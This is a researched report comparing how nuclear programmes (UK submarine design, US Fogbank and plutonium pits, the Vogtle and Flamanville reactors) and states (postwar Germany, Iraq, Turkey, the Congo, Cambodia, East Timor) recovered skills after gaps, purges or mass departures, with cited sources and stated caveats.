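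Regular orders are a better way to keep people in practice, and they can also make each submarine cheaper. RAND compared building rates at Barrow for five more Astute submarines followed by four missile submarines. Starting an Astute every 18 months and then a missile submarine every 36 months would keep the workforce almost level, and each Astute would cost about £115 million in labour and overheads. Starting an Astute every 30 months and then a missile submarine every 24 months would mean shrinking the workforce and then rebuilding it, which would raise that cost to £129 million.

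The United States faced its own design gap in 2007, the first since it began designing nuclear submarines. Another RAND study, *Sustaining the Ability to Design Nuclear Submarines* (Schank, Arena and colleagues, 2007), found that keeping surplus designers was cheaper than letting them go and rebuilding the workforce later.

| | Britain, 2005 | United States, 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How many people would preserve the skills? | How many would make the next design cheapest? |
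| Designers and engineers to keep | About 200 | About 800 at Electric Boat, or 1,050 at Newport News, the other submarine yard |
| Next design | 15 years, starting around 2008 | 15 years, starting in 2014 |
| Estimated yearly cost | About £15 million | $30–35 million for the navy's own design centre alone |

The American totals include people already needed for work on existing submarines. The totals would rise or fall by a few hundred if the next design began at a different time or needed more or less work.

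Scale explains only part of the difference between the British and American figures. RAND says that American submarine designs typically use two to three times as many people as British ones. Dividing the American figures by two or three gives roughly 270 to 525 people, still more than 200. This crude comparison suggests that the smallest team able to preserve the skills may be smaller than the team that would save the most money.

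Schank and colleagues also found a way to avoid most of the gap. If the navy started the next design in 2009 and spread it over 20 years, the yards would not need to keep surplus designers, and the total cost could be even lower. But parts of the design might be out of date by the time the first submarine was launched.

### Have the skills returned?

Barrow had recovered some of its skill by 2011. It had delivered Astute, was building several more boats, and had better systems for planning and supply. The MOD had increased its team there to more than 30 and taken back design authority for the fourth boat onwards.

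But experience on the first boat did not make the second one quick to build. The Barrow yard took almost six and a half years from laying Astute's keel to launching it, and over seven for the second boat, Ambush. The yard may have done more of the work on Ambush before launch, so the comparison is imperfect. People RAND interviewed also worried that some fixes made to Astute during testing were not reaching the later boats.

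The programme has lasted a long time. Allison reported in *Nuclear deterrent progress continues amid rising risks* that the MOD had told Parliament, before spring 2026, that it was on track to deliver the seventh and final boat. Building seven submarines of one class has given Barrow steady practice in construction, but much less in designing a new class.

The Dreadnought class, which will replace Vanguard, is a better test of design skill. The National Audit Office's *The Defence Nuclear Enterprise* (2018) put its arrival in the early 2030s, when the oldest Vanguard boat will be nearly 40 years old. In 2005, RAND had recommended replacing those boats at 30 to 35, because waiting until 40 could leave designers with too little work for over a decade. Britain kept the boats longer but had started the replacement programme by 2011. Design and construction will therefore take about 20 years,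 much like the schedule Schank and colleagues proposed for the United States.

In its report on 2023–24, a government watchdog rated the £4 billion Rolls-Royce programme to supply the submarine's reactor "red" for the third year running, meaning that successful delivery appeared unachievable. The rating is official, but the source used here, *Britain's nuclear submarines upgrade unachievable*, is from CND, which campaigns against nuclear weapons. The rating shows that recovery at the shipyard is not enough if a supplier is struggling, whatever the cause.

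The MOD also repeated one of Astute's mistakes when it built new nuclear facilities. Auditors found that work had begun before the designs were mature enough and that the ministry lacked technical skills, according to Forces News' *UK's Nuclear Weapons Programme £1.3bn Over Budget, Watchdog Warns*. Ripley's *UK NAO reports major increase in nuclear infrastructure costs* says that the cost of one project, a set of buildings at Barrow for assembling sections of Dreadnought submarines, rose by £240 million, or 116 percent, in four years. Designing a building takes different skills from designing a submarine, so this is stronger evidence about the ministry as a customer than about the yard.

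In July 2026, as the programme was entering a new building phase, the government announced another £8.4 billion for the nuclear deterrent, according to the Dreadnought Alliance's *Latest News* (2026). An analyst quoted in RUSI's *BBC 5 Live* (2026) said that the money was not all new. The alliance's top priority is to deliver the first boat on time. Nobody can compare Dreadnought's final delay with Astute's 57 months until that boat is delivered.

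After Astute, Britain plans to build an attack submarine called SSN-AUKUS, which it is developing with Australia and the United States. Design work on it overlaps with the construction of Dreadnought, so designers can move from one to the other as they did before the 1990s. But Britain will have to share scarce experts between the two programmes and help Australia, which has never built a nuclear submarine, train its own workforce.

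## Can nuclear work be restarted after it has stopped?

Weapons plants and reactor builders have restarted nuclear work after long gaps, but they took 8 to 17 years to produce a first acceptable result. They spent only part of that time recovering lost skills.

| Work | Stopped | Restarted | First accepted result | Time taken | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fogbank, a secret US warhead material | About 1990 | 2000 | 2008 | 8 years | About 1 year |
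| Plutonium pits, the cores of US warheads | 1989 | 1996 | 2007 | 11 years | None, by a schedule set in 2000 |
| Vogtle 3, a reactor in Georgia | Late 1970s | 2013 | 2023 | 10 years | About 7 years |
| Flamanville 3, a reactor in France | 1991 | 2007 | 2024 | 17 years | About 12 years |

For the reactors, the dates in the second column show when builders last started a reactor they later finished. For years afterward, they were still completing reactors started earlier.

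### Why the new Fogbank failed

Fogbank is part of several American warheads, including the W76, which submarines carry. The Y-12 plant in Tennessee stopped making it around 1990 and dismantled the production line, leaving only a small pilot plant. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for warheads, needed more Fogbank to refurbish the W76. The agency had kept few records of the process, and almost everyone who knew the work had retired or left, according to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009).

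NNSA knew this was one of the biggest risks in the program, so it planned to open a new plant by March 2005, which would leave two years to relearn the process. Meanwhile, staff would practice in the pilot plant, and researchers would develop a substitute that was easier to make.

The new Fogbank plant opened about a year late. It was the first manufacturing facility Y-12 had built in 30 years, and the contractor underestimated how long it would take to train and certify staff. NNSA also imposed stricter safety requirements late in the project. Practice in the pilot plant stopped in 2003, when NNSA moved the money to other warheads, and only partly resumed in 2004. NNSA had dropped the substitute material early on, partly because it was confident it could make Fogbank again, although its own review of an earlier refurbishment had warned against assuming that "we did it before so we can do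 it again".

In March 2007 NNSA found problems with the final batches. It put its laboratories and factories on an emergency footing but still missed its September deadline for the first refurbished warhead.

The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* summarizes an official Los Alamos article that explained the cause. Staff had reconstructed the process from historical records, and the new material came out purer than the old. But Fogbank needed one of the impurities that the new process removed. The original workers had never recorded or controlled that impurity because they had not realized it mattered.

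Interviewing those workers before they retired would probably not have helped, because none of them knew about the impurity. The old production line had made good Fogbank by accident, and it would have continued to do so if Y-12 had kept it running. Part of an organization's ability to do its work therefore depends on its equipment and routines, and keeping the staff is not enough to preserve that ability when work stops.

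In a statement reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), NNSA denied that it had ever lost the recipe. It said that any new production line for a complex material runs into trouble, and that retirements had made this one harder. The disagreement is partly about words, because NNSA did have a recipe, but nobody could tell that it was incomplete until the product failed.

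### How much of the Fogbank delay came from lost knowledge?

NNSA had allowed two years to relearn the process, and it was making good Fogbank by spring 2008, roughly two years after the plant opened. It missed its deadline because the plant opened late, and GAO noted that the two delays were almost exactly the same length. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation concluded that poor planning had done at least as much harm as the lack of trained staff. But with an experienced workforce and a complete recipe, NNSA might not have needed those two years.

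The problems cost $69 million. NNSA spent $22 million of this on fixing production and $23 million on reviving the substitute. The other $24 million went to Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles warheads, which had to stay ready for a year with nothing to assemble. Part of that money kept its technicians in practice, so Pantex was in effect maintaining a retained cadre. (Some accounts put the total at $92 million, but they count the substitute twice.)

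Y-12 has since resumed making another material, a "binary" alloy that goes into the cases around key warhead components. In November 2026 NNSA approved it to make the alloy for the first time in 20 years, according to the Department of Energy's *U.S. Restores Key Nuclear Weapons Manufacturing Capability After 20 Years* (2026). The United States had relied on a limited stock during that time. The department does not give the date when Y-12 began trying to make the alloy again, so the 20 years measure how long the stock lasted, not how long the skill took to recover.

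### From Rocky Flats to Los Alamos

The Rocky Flats plant in Colorado made up to 2,000 pits a year during the Cold War, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Weapon "Pit" Production* (2015). In June 1989 federal agents raided the plant over suspected environmental crimes. The Energy Department suspended production later that year and eventually demolished the plant.

In 1996 the government gave Los Alamos the job of recreating the pit for the W88 submarine warhead. Inspectors destroy some pits to check how they are ageing, and Rocky Flats had made too few W88 spares. NNSA explained that Los Alamos had the only complete set of plutonium manufacturing equipment left in the country.

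Los Alamos had much more to work with than the Fogbank team. Its staff already handled plutonium, and Rocky Flats had left hundreds of boxes of data, laboratory notebooks, welding procedures and drawings (Coggeshall, 2020, *Raiders of the Lost Archive*). The laboratory still needed a lot of practice, making nine development pits between 1998 and 2002 before it made the first pit that followed an approved process in 2003. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Tracking Pit Production* counts 20 practice pits by 2006.

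Inspectors accepted the first new pit for the stockpile in June 2007. Los Alamos National Laboratory had spent the four years since 2003 showing that its pits would work as well as those from Rocky Flats. Earlier generations could check this by exploding a weapon underground, but the United States had stopped testing in 1992. Los Alamos therefore spent at least a third of the 11 years proving that the pits would work, after its staff had learned how to make them. Even a workforce that had never stopped making pits would have needed some of that time if it had moved to a new building.

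Los Alamos made its first pit on time, meeting NNSA's target of September 2007, but it never made many. The 29 pits it produced between 2007 and 2011 were about as many as Rocky Flats could have made in a week. The Department of Energy's *Quarterly Pit Production Report* (2012) records that those 29 took 40 attempts, and that 18 were for the stockpile and most of the rest for testing.

Production stopped again in 2012, according to Physics Today's *Concerns about aging plutonium drive need for new weapon cores*, which links the stoppage to the modernization of the laboratory's old buildings. Spaulding and Asplund (2026), in *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits*, point to a safety failure in 2011, when workers mishandled plutonium rods while arranging them for a photograph. The laboratory later shut its plutonium facility for several years. Some of the specialists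 who prevent accidental chain reactions resigned, so the laboratory lost skilled people while it was supposed to be rebuilding.

The next accepted pit came on 1 October 2024, for a new warhead called the W87-1. That was 35 years after Rocky Flats stopped, but the government did not want many pits for much of that time, so the gap does not measure how long the skill took to recover. Weiner (2020) reports that officials postponed or abandoned several plans for a larger plant at Los Alamos for lack of money or a clear justification. In 2006 JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, also judged that most of the old pits would last at least 100 years. The oldest are now about 48.

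### Pit production in 2026

In 2019 Congress required NNSA to make at least 80 pits a year by 2030. The agency planned to make 30 at Los Alamos and 50 at a new plant in South Carolina. That plant is now due in September 2035 and will cost over $22 billion, according to *NNSA Charts Buildup as Delays Mount* (Liang, 2026). In February 2026 a senior NNSA official responded by setting Los Alamos a goal of 60 pits a year by the end of 2028.

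It is hard to tell how close Los Alamos is to that goal. The law also called for 10 pits in fiscal 2024, 20 in 2025 and 30 in 2026, but NNSA would not tell The Washington Times (2025) whether it had met the requirement because the number is classified. In April 2026 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, told Congress that the laboratory had "just begun" production (Salem 2026, *EnergySec*). His statement came 18 months after the first W87-1 pit and suggests that output was still low.

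Los Alamos may have slowed its expansion by concentrating on that first pit. GAO found that the laboratory had given the pit priority over installing the equipment needed to make 30 a year. The laboratory also had trouble buying gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets in which people handle plutonium. More experienced staff would not have solved these equipment and supply problems.

NNSA's construction projects run late even when they don't involve recovering a lost process. The main building of a new uranium plant at Y-12, which will take over work the site already does, is about six years behind schedule. Skill is still a concern at Los Alamos, where Spaulding warned in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Ask a Scientist* that an inexperienced workforce would be using new equipment and procedures under time pressure. The organization opposes making new pits, but the risk is the same whether or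 not the country needs them.

### What happened when reactor building resumed

American utilities ordered many reactors in the 1960s and early 1970s and then almost stopped. With few new reactors on order, the number of bachelor's degrees in nuclear engineering fell steeply between the late 1970s and about 2000, and around half the departments closed or merged. The number of degrees then rose several-fold by the mid-2010s, when utilities were planning new reactors.

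The supply of nuclear engineering graduates recovered within about 15 years without special difficulty, because the remaining departments could take more students. But a degree is only the start of an engineer's training, and nuclear engineers are a small part of the workforce that builds a reactor. Welders, electricians, pipefitters and managers who had worked to nuclear standards were harder to find.

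At Vogtle, two new reactors entered service in July 2023 and April 2024, each about seven years late. The project cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate. Some of its problems look like the result of lost skill. A factory in Louisiana sent large prefabricated sections late and with defects, and contractors struggled to plan the work and keep enough electricians. Other causes had little to do with the gap in reactor construction. Westinghouse had not finished the detailed design of its new reactor when construction began, and a new rule on aircraft impacts had forced changes to it. Westinghouse went bankrupt in 2017, and the utility had to take over managing the project.

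China had been building reactors continuously, so it offers a rough way to separate the effects of lost skill from those of a new design. Its first reactor of the Vogtle type, at Sanmen, took over nine years to build, only about a year less than Vogtle 3. So a new design was enough to cause a long delay even for experienced builders. Trouble with American-made pumps caused part of that delay. The comparison may understate the American skill problem, because Vogtle's builders started four years later and could learn from Sanmen.

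The French reactor Flamanville 3 took 17 years to reach the grid, and its cost rose from €3.3 billion to about €13 billion. China's first reactor of the same type, at Taishan, took nine years. The Chinese builders could learn from mistakes made in France and Finland, and they worked under a different regulator, so the eight-year difference does not measure lost skill. But in a 2019 review for EDF, Flamanville's owner, the industrialist Jean-Martin Folz named a widespread loss of skills as one cause of the delays and cost overruns, alongside unrealistic estimates, unfinished design work and weak management.

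Welding at Flamanville shows how these causes combine. EDF had chosen an unusually strict standard for some of the main steam pipes, but not all of its contractors' welds met it. In 2019 the regulator told EDF to repair eight welds that were very hard to reach, and the repairs took years. A more lenient regulator would have shortened the delay, but the regulator was enforcing EDF's own standard. Builders with recent practice would have been more likely to pass the requirement on correctly and to notice early that the welds fell short.

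Workers regained their skills quickly once they could repeat the work. The Vogtle 3 reactor took almost five months to go from its first chain reaction to commercial service, and Vogtle 4 took two and a half. But France and the United States did not keep building, and much of the experienced workforce took other jobs. Britain, which is building both reactors and submarines, estimated in 2024 that it would need about 40,000 more nuclear workers by 2030.

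Some attempts to restart nuclear construction fail. In 2013, two utilities in South Carolina began building two reactors of the same type as Vogtle's. They abandoned the project in 2017, after spending about $9 billion.

### How much did people have to reinvent?

MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that a country which stopped making nuclear weapons would have to reinvent part of the skill. Fogbank is the clearest support for this, because the staff had to discover something that was not in any document and that no former worker knew. The pits are weaker support. Los Alamos had to make many practice pits despite having excellent records, but it was also working in a different building and could not test the result. The reactor builders were mostly learning new designs, so it is hard to say how much they were reinventing.

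None of these cases tests the full claim, which was about weapons designers after two generations without practice. In every case, people with closely related skills were still at work. Los Alamos scientists could investigate the bad Fogbank, and Vogtle already had two older reactors with experienced operators. A country that had lost those people too should expect to take longer than the times in the table.

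A trial run is a cheap way to find information missing from the records. Y-12's pilot plant had already shown that certain techniques strongly affected the quality of Fogbank, and more work there might have exposed the problem before the new plant opened.

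## How did states restore administration after purges or mass departures of officials?

States that purged part of their administration have usually refilled the posts within about six years, by taking dismissed officials back, borrowing others or hiring beginners. States that lost nearly all their skilled officials kept some services running with foreigners, but years later they still had very few qualified people of their own.

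The table covers the partial losses. The shares are not strictly comparable, because they describe different groups of staff.

| Case | Who lost their posts | Who filled them | Did the former officials return? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Germany, from 1945 | About three-quarters of officials above the rank of clerk in one town, Marburg | Officials whom the Nazis had dismissed, then many whom the Allies had dismissed | Most had by the early 1950s |
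| East Germany, from 1990 | Mainly leading officials | West Germans in many senior posts, retrained East Germans below them | Many ordinary staff never left |
| Iraq, from 2003 | Up to 100,000 Baath Party members | Partly the same people | Most could, but not to senior posts |
| Turkey, from 2016 | Nearly 150,000 public employees, including almost a third of judges and prosecutors | New recruits, in the courts | No general return |

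### Western Germany took most of its officials back

After Germany's defeat in 1945, the Allied powers removed active Nazis from public office, a policy known as denazification. They also automatically arrested many police officers and civil servants. According to the AlliiertenMuseum, a Berlin museum about the western Allies, the occupying powers interned more than 400,000 Germans between 1945 and 1950 without first reviewing each case, though not all of them were officials.

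The share of officials who lost their jobs varied from town to town, partly because cautious American officers dismissed more people than their orders required. Marburg's first military governor later wrote that he had removed three-quarters of the officials above the rank of clerk or laborer.

The Allies could recruit officials whom the Nazis had dismissed. In October 1945 a British member of Parliament asked whether these people could have their old posts back, since it was hard to find enough Germans for public office. The war secretary replied that this was already the constant policy in the British zone (Hansard, 1945). Some of these officials had been out of office for up to 12 years, so their skills may have faded.

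Many of the people the Allies had dismissed also returned. In *The Present Status of Denazification*, High Commissioner McCloy (1950) wrote that the first aim in the American zone was to replace Nazis in leading positions with democrats. He wrote that the Americans moved to individual hearings before German tribunals when it became clear that excluding millions of people would destabilize the country.

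A West German law of 1951 allowed most of the officials who were still excluded to return. The country's supreme court later ruled that dismissed officials had only been suspended, which entitled them to seniority and pension rights for their time away. Most were already back in office by then, according to JTA's *German Court Rules on Reinstatement of Dismissed Nazi Officials*.

Western Germany recovered much of its experienced staff in about six years. The effect of their absence on services is hard to separate from the effects of bombing, hunger and the arrival of millions of refugees. Their return was also politically damaging, because many of the people who knew how to run a department had done so for the Nazis.

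### East Germany borrowed officials from the west

When East Germany joined West Germany in October 1990, it adopted West German law almost immediately. Many of its leading officials lost their posts for political reasons and had to be replaced. Those who stayed had to learn a new job, and some agencies, including the tax offices, were new.

West Germany supplied the former East Germany with senior officials and the design of its institutions. Derlien argues in *German Unification and Bureaucratic Transformation* that these imports were essential but produced copies of western structures and little innovation. Other formerly communist countries had no such neighbor to provide officials or a model to copy.

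The new tax offices in eastern Germany provide the best evidence on whether officials on loan pass on their skills. One or more partner offices in West Germany lent officials to each new office, according to the University of Hohenheim. West Germans also trained their eastern colleagues on the job, and some moved east permanently.

Administrative aid is usually tailored to what an office needs, according to the research funder DFG's project description. Simply comparing offices that received more help with those that received less would therefore be misleading. If the weakest offices received the most help, the help could look useless even if it worked. Dwenger and Gumpert (2025), in *Building Capacity in the Public Administration*, avoided this problem by using the highly decentralized way the partner offices had organized their help.

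Dwenger and Gumpert found that these temporary postings significantly increased the amount of work the eastern offices did in the short term, with an estimated return on investment of 1.5 to 3.1. The postings also improved the quality of the work in the long term, which suggests that the East Germans had learned something and not just benefited from extra staff. They think this was mainly because the visitors passed on tacit knowledge. They infer this from where the effect was larger and smaller, because nobody can measure tacit knowledge directly.

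Help worked best when it came from offices with a strong administrative tradition, combined training for specific tasks with broader support, and involved postings that were neither very short nor very long. These findings show how much the visitors added, but not how long an eastern tax office would have taken to learn the work alone.

The June 1994 article *Administrative Assistance* (German History in Documents and Images) describes the first phase of rebuilding eastern Germany's administration as ending less than four years after unification. According to the article, western help was useful overall, though not everyone who came was useful. One expert flew in from Bonn, inspected her modest office and went straight home. Another official on loan seemed mainly interested in buying cheap property. A western department head complained that too few East Germans held leading posts and that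 his western colleagues' perfectionism sometimes slowed the work.

### Iraq dismissed its managers

In May 2003 the Coalition Provisional Authority (CPA), the American-led occupation government of Iraq, began dismissing members of Saddam Hussein's Baath Party from public jobs. According to the Middle East Institute, the CPA's order covered everyone in the party's top four ranks and any full member who worked in the top three levels of management, so it affected managers most.

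Party membership did not reliably indicate what someone had done. Teachers, for example, could receive a bonus of ten times their $5 monthly salary for becoming full members, according to press reports cited by the Council on Foreign Relations.

Ali al-Lami, a member of the Iraqi commission that later took over de-Baathification, said that the policy had affected no more than 100,000 people and that 80 percent of them were entitled to return as ordinary civil servants, but not to leading positions, according to a translation published by Cole (2005) in *De-Baathification Statistics*. Al-Lami had an interest in making the policy sound moderate. Even if all those entitled to return had done so, the ministries would still have lacked many of their former managers.

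The education ministry suffered most. It had dismissed 16,149 staff by June 2004, according to *Iraq's De-Baathification Still Haunts the Country, Holds Lessons for Others*, from the International Center for Transitional Justice, which advises countries on dealing with past abuses. The damage to schools was so severe that the Coalition Provisional Authority ordered many of the staff reinstated. In Kirkuk province, the American commander had already given teachers and doctors an amnesty on his own authority to get around the de-Baathification order, a British official who worked there told the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the war.

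It is unclear how much harm the dismissals did beyond the schools. ICTJ's *Lessons of De-Baathification in Iraq* (2013) blames them for the collapse of many state functions. Andy Bearpark, the CPA's director of operations, told the Iraq Inquiry that he thought some of the effects were less severe than critics claimed, but admitted he had no evidence. ICTJ's researchers also found frustrating gaps, despite unusual access to the commission's staff and files. Looting and then an insurgency began at about the same time as the dismissals, and either could have stopped a ministry from working even with all its managers in place.

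### Turkey filled its courts with beginners

After a failed coup in July 2016, the Turkish government dismissed public employees whom it accused of links to the Gülen movement, an Islamic network that it blamed for the coup. It had dismissed nearly 150,000 by 2019, including almost a third of the country's judges and prosecutors, according to the Human Rights Foundation (2019). A year after the coup, the justice minister said that over 4,000 judges and prosecutors had gone, Asharq Al-Awsat reported. In the *Joint Statement on 10 years of Destruction of Judicial Independence* (Rechters voor Rechters, 2026), judges' associations put the number at more than 4,500.

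Turkey's government quickly replaced the judges and prosecutors it had purged. If those purged were almost a third of the total, the country had perhaps 12,000 to 15,000 judges and prosecutors before the purge. By 2020 it had about 21,000. But at least 45 percent of them had three years' experience or less, according to a Reuters calculation quoted in an opinion article, RealClearWorld's *Erdogan's Judges Are Making a Mockery of Justice* (2020).

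More than 9,000 judges and prosecutors were inexperienced, roughly twice the number the government had dismissed. The purge therefore explains only part of the inexperience, and the rest came from the rapid expansion of the courts. Measured by headcount alone, the workforce recovered completely within four years.

The purge also increased the courts' caseload. More than half a million people had come under investigation since the coup, and about 30,000 were still awaiting trial in late 2019, according to Reuters reporting quoted by the Stockholm Center for Freedom. Some suspects spent months in jail without an indictment. Experienced judges would have struggled with that many cases too, so the delays do not measure how much skill the courts had lost.

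Turkey's government later dismissed some of the replacements too. Of another 26 judges and prosecutors it dismissed one July, 19 had taken up their posts after the coup attempt, according to Duvar English's *Judges and prosecutors recently dismissed due to 'ties with Gülen'*. The judges' associations argue that the dismissals became a way of transforming the judiciary and were never a temporary response to a crisis. If so, the government was not trying to rebuild the old judiciary, and it makes little sense to ask how long rebuilding took.

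### What does turnover cost when replacements are easy to find?

Researchers can use Brazil's municipal elections to measure the effect of replacing public staff when there is no war, coup or occupation. When a new party wins the mayor's office, it often appoints its own people throughout the local administration.

Municipalities that change parties may differ from the others in many ways, so comparing the two groups directly would prove little. Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco (2022), in *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services*, compared municipalities where the ruling party had narrowly lost with others where it had narrowly won. When only a few votes decide the result, the two groups should be much the same apart from who won. (Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.)

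In municipalities where a new party took over, test scores in municipal schools were 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations lower, which would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 47th or 48th. Akhtari and colleagues reported in an earlier draft that these schools replaced headmasters and teachers at a much higher rate. Scores did not change in local schools that the municipality did not run, so a wider local upheaval is unlikely to have been responsible.

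Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco also examined municipal employment records in a companion paper, *Political Turnover and Bureaucratic Disruption*. The share of new employees was 11 percentage points higher after a change of party, and the municipalities hired them within the first few months. As in Turkey, the government had more staff afterward, but many of them were new.

*Political Turnover Negatively Affects the Quality of Public Services* (2023), a replication of the school study, reproduces the main results with minor differences in computation. The test scores come from one year after the election, according to the American Economic Association, so they do not show how long the harm lasts. A new party may also change school policy or spending, and the comparison cannot separate the effects of those changes from the effects of losing experienced staff. The effect is small, but the municipalities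 kept most of their employees and could hire replacements within months.

### The Congo had almost nobody to promote

The Congo became independent from Belgium on 30 June 1960. Belgians had held almost every post that required administrative or technical skill, and thousands left when disorder broke out within days of independence. The United Nations organized a large civilian operation to keep essential services going. Its account of the first year shows that few qualified people remained.

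| Service | European staff before | Remaining at the lowest count | Position by mid-1961 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post | 175 officials | 1 | Mail flowed at a satisfactory standard, but the accounts were close to chaos |
| Telecommunications | About 328 technicians | 24 | All important circuits worked, but spare parts were running out |
| Medicine | About 760 doctors | About 200 | Hospitals in the main towns were open, but too many districts had no doctor |
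| Secondary and technical schools | About 2,500 teachers | Not known | 64 teachers recruited by the UN were at work |

In the ministries, clerks and bookkeepers became directors and secretaries-general without any special preparation, because the country had only a handful of college graduates.

Foreigners arrived quickly to work in the most urgent services. A few weeks after an appeal by the Red Cross, over 150 doctors and nurses from some 25 countries were working in the Congo, according to the WHO, the UN's health agency. By the end of August, 33 foreign telecommunications technicians had also arrived. They were only a tenth of the number the Belgians had employed, but they were enough to repair exchanges and transmitters and keep the main lines open.

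Other posts were harder to fill. In the summer of 1960 the UN thought it might need as many as 1,500 teachers, and that autumn it agreed to recruit up to 500. About a third of the recruits then refused to come because of the violence, and only 69 had arrived by mid-March. Five soon left, and 29 of the remaining 64 came from Haiti, where educated people spoke French. The UN also had to turn down some doctors because they did not speak French.

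The services recovered at different speeds partly because some of their tasks were easier to check than others. Three foreign experts helped the post office clear its backlog and move the mail, and anyone could see whether a letter had arrived. The experts had much less success with postal money orders and the public funds that passed through post offices, where untrained officials could make mistakes or steal without anyone noticing. The postal service also had less work because the volume of mail in the capital had fallen by half.

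### How the Congolese trained their own officials

By June 1961 about 1,000 Congolese had enrolled in UN courses inside the country, and around 90 had gone abroad. Most of the courses were short and were for people already doing the job. For instance, about 300 senior civil servants took a two-month course in administration, law, public finance and statistics, and their ministries released them every afternoon to attend.

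A National School of Law and Administration opened in February 1961 with 180 students. It offered a year of general education, two years of specialized study and a year of practical training, so its first students could not finish until about 1965.

The UN also began training 27 air traffic controllers in January 1961. It expected the ten best to start work as assistant controllers by the end of the year, and the rest to qualify in 1962. Instructors reported that the trainees regularly earned higher marks than students who had taken the same course elsewhere. So Congolese trainees could learn as fast as students elsewhere if they had enough prior schooling.

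Many Congolese lacked the education to replace departing Europeans because the colonial administration had given them little opportunity to get it. It had employed Congolese telecommunications staff only as operators, and they needed more general education before they could start technical training. In 1959–60, the upper classes of the Congolese secondary schools had only 742 pupils. If those classes covered at least two years, no more than about 370 pupils a year would have finished. The secondary schools alone needed at least 250 new teachers a year for ten years to replace the Europeans, and hospitals, ministries, courts and the telephone service all needed staff from the same small group.

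Medicine took longest to rebuild. In July 1960 the Congo had no Congolese doctors, and at the existing rate of admissions its university would have needed nearly a century to train enough. The UN found it faster to train the country's medical assistants as doctors. They had already completed six years of medical training after three or four years of secondary school, and could qualify after another three or four years of study.

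About 60 of these assistants were studying in France by mid-1961. According to a WHO photograph caption, 108 were studying there two years after independence, when the Congo had two Congolese doctors. The man in the photograph, a former medical assistant, was due to graduate in 1963. The first sizable group of doctors therefore took about three years to train, but only because the Belgians had already taught them most of what they needed.

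Meanwhile, the number of foreign officials kept rising. The UN's civilian program peaked at about 2,000 experts in 1963–64, according to UN Peacekeeping. This rise could have happened even if the Congolese were making progress, because the fighting had eased enough for more experts to work safely and the program covered many services that the Belgians had neglected. But after three or four years, the Congo was still far from running its administration without help.

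### Cambodia and East Timor

In Cambodia, the Khmer Rouge government of 1975–79 deliberately killed educated people. According to Cultural Survival, an indigenous rights organization, only 45 doctors survived, and 20 of them then left the country. The population had been about 7 million, and between 1 and 3 million people died. That left 25 doctors for 4 to 6 million people, or at least 160,000 people per doctor.

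Cambodia also had 26 pharmacists, 28 dentists and 728 medical students. The students were the quickest source of new doctors, but they outnumbered the remaining doctors 29 to 1. The IRS, by comparison, assigned three trainees to each coach.

The medical faculty had to borrow its teachers. My Samedy, who helped reopen it, asked old friends in Hanoi to send professors who spoke French, the language in which many Cambodian and Vietnamese doctors had trained. The Cambodia Daily's *Diplomats Recall Cambodia After the Khmer Rouge* describes this as an exception, because students in higher education normally had to learn in Russian or another language of a socialist country. (AI systems, which work in many languages, might avoid this difficulty.)

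Cambodia's schools reopened long before they recovered. The new government founded its education ministry in February 1979, less than two months after the Khmer Rouge fell. Im Sethy, a later education minister, said that only 15 percent of teachers, professors and other intellectuals had survived, according to The Phnom Penh Post's *Minister touts school gains*. He told DW's *Starting anew* (2011) that about 20 percent of his own colleagues had survived. Both figures are rough, but either would mean most classes needed a new teacher. The government asked anyone with some education to teach those who had less.

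This staffed classrooms quickly, but many of the teachers were not competent. Seng's *People's Republic of Kampuchea, 1979-1991* explains that some trained teachers who had survived the killings went abroad or took other government jobs. Thirty years later, DW found that literacy was still one of the government's main concerns and that many people could not read a street sign. The loss of teachers cannot explain all of this, because Cambodia was also very poor and fighting continued through the 1980s.

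East Timor lost its administration in 1999, when it voted to leave Indonesia. Militias opposed to independence then attacked people across the territory, according to PKSOI (2020), a US Army institute. Many of the territory's teachers and other professionals had come from elsewhere in Indonesia, and they left. Parliament of Australia's *Economic and social development* (1999) describes the remaining Timorese workforce as largely unskilled. In 1996, three-quarters of workers worked in agriculture.

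The UN took over the whole government of East Timor, with broader powers than it had ever had in one country. In 2000 it created eight departments, four headed by Timorese and four by senior UN officials, according to Peace Accords Matrix's *UN Transitional Authority*. It gradually gave more posts to Timorese, which it called "Timorization", and handed over power in May 2002. The handover took under three years, but its date was set politically and does not show that the new officials were proficient.

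East Timor had some experienced or educated people to draw on, who had been middle-ranking officials under Indonesia or had studied at Indonesian universities. But many former officials had fled to the Indonesian side of the island. In early 2000, UN Peacekeeping reported that they wanted guarantees about their safety, benefits and job prospects before they returned. The UN also competed for qualified Timorese with the civil service it was setting up. It hired them on temporary contracts, and some then hesitated to join the civil service.

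A Timorese rights activist, Ajiza Magno, complained in 2001 that the mission often seemed to be a way for foreigners to build their CVs. Whether or not that was fair, officials on short postings had less reason than permanent staff to spend time teaching.

### Did fast recoveries depend on recalled or borrowed officials?

Western Germany rebuilt its administration after the Second World War by recalling dismissed officials, while eastern Germany borrowed officials from the west after reunification. Both had functioning administrations within a few years, and the study of East German tax offices provides good evidence that the borrowed officials themselves helped.

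Turkey refilled its courts without recalling anyone or bringing in foreign judges. This restored the number of judges and prosecutors but not their level of experience, since nearly half were beginners. About two-thirds of the old judiciary had stayed, so the new recruits had colleagues to learn from.

Communist East Germany is an exception. When it was founded in 1949, hardly any of its top civil servants had worked in public administration under the Nazis, according to early results in the University of Kassel's *New Elites*. Yet the state lasted forty years. This suggests that a state can replace its senior officials with outsiders, at least if it is willing to change how it governs. But the evidence is incomplete and covers only top officials, so experienced people may have stayed in lower posts. The territory had also been under Soviet control since 1945.

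Rwanda began building a new tax authority in 1997, three years after the genocide. Within six years, domestic revenue had risen from 9.5 to 13 percent of GDP, according to ECDPM's *Developing capacity for tax administration*. But foreign donors helped pay for the authority, and some of the increase may have come from the country's wider recovery, so this does not show that an agency can rebuild so quickly on its own.

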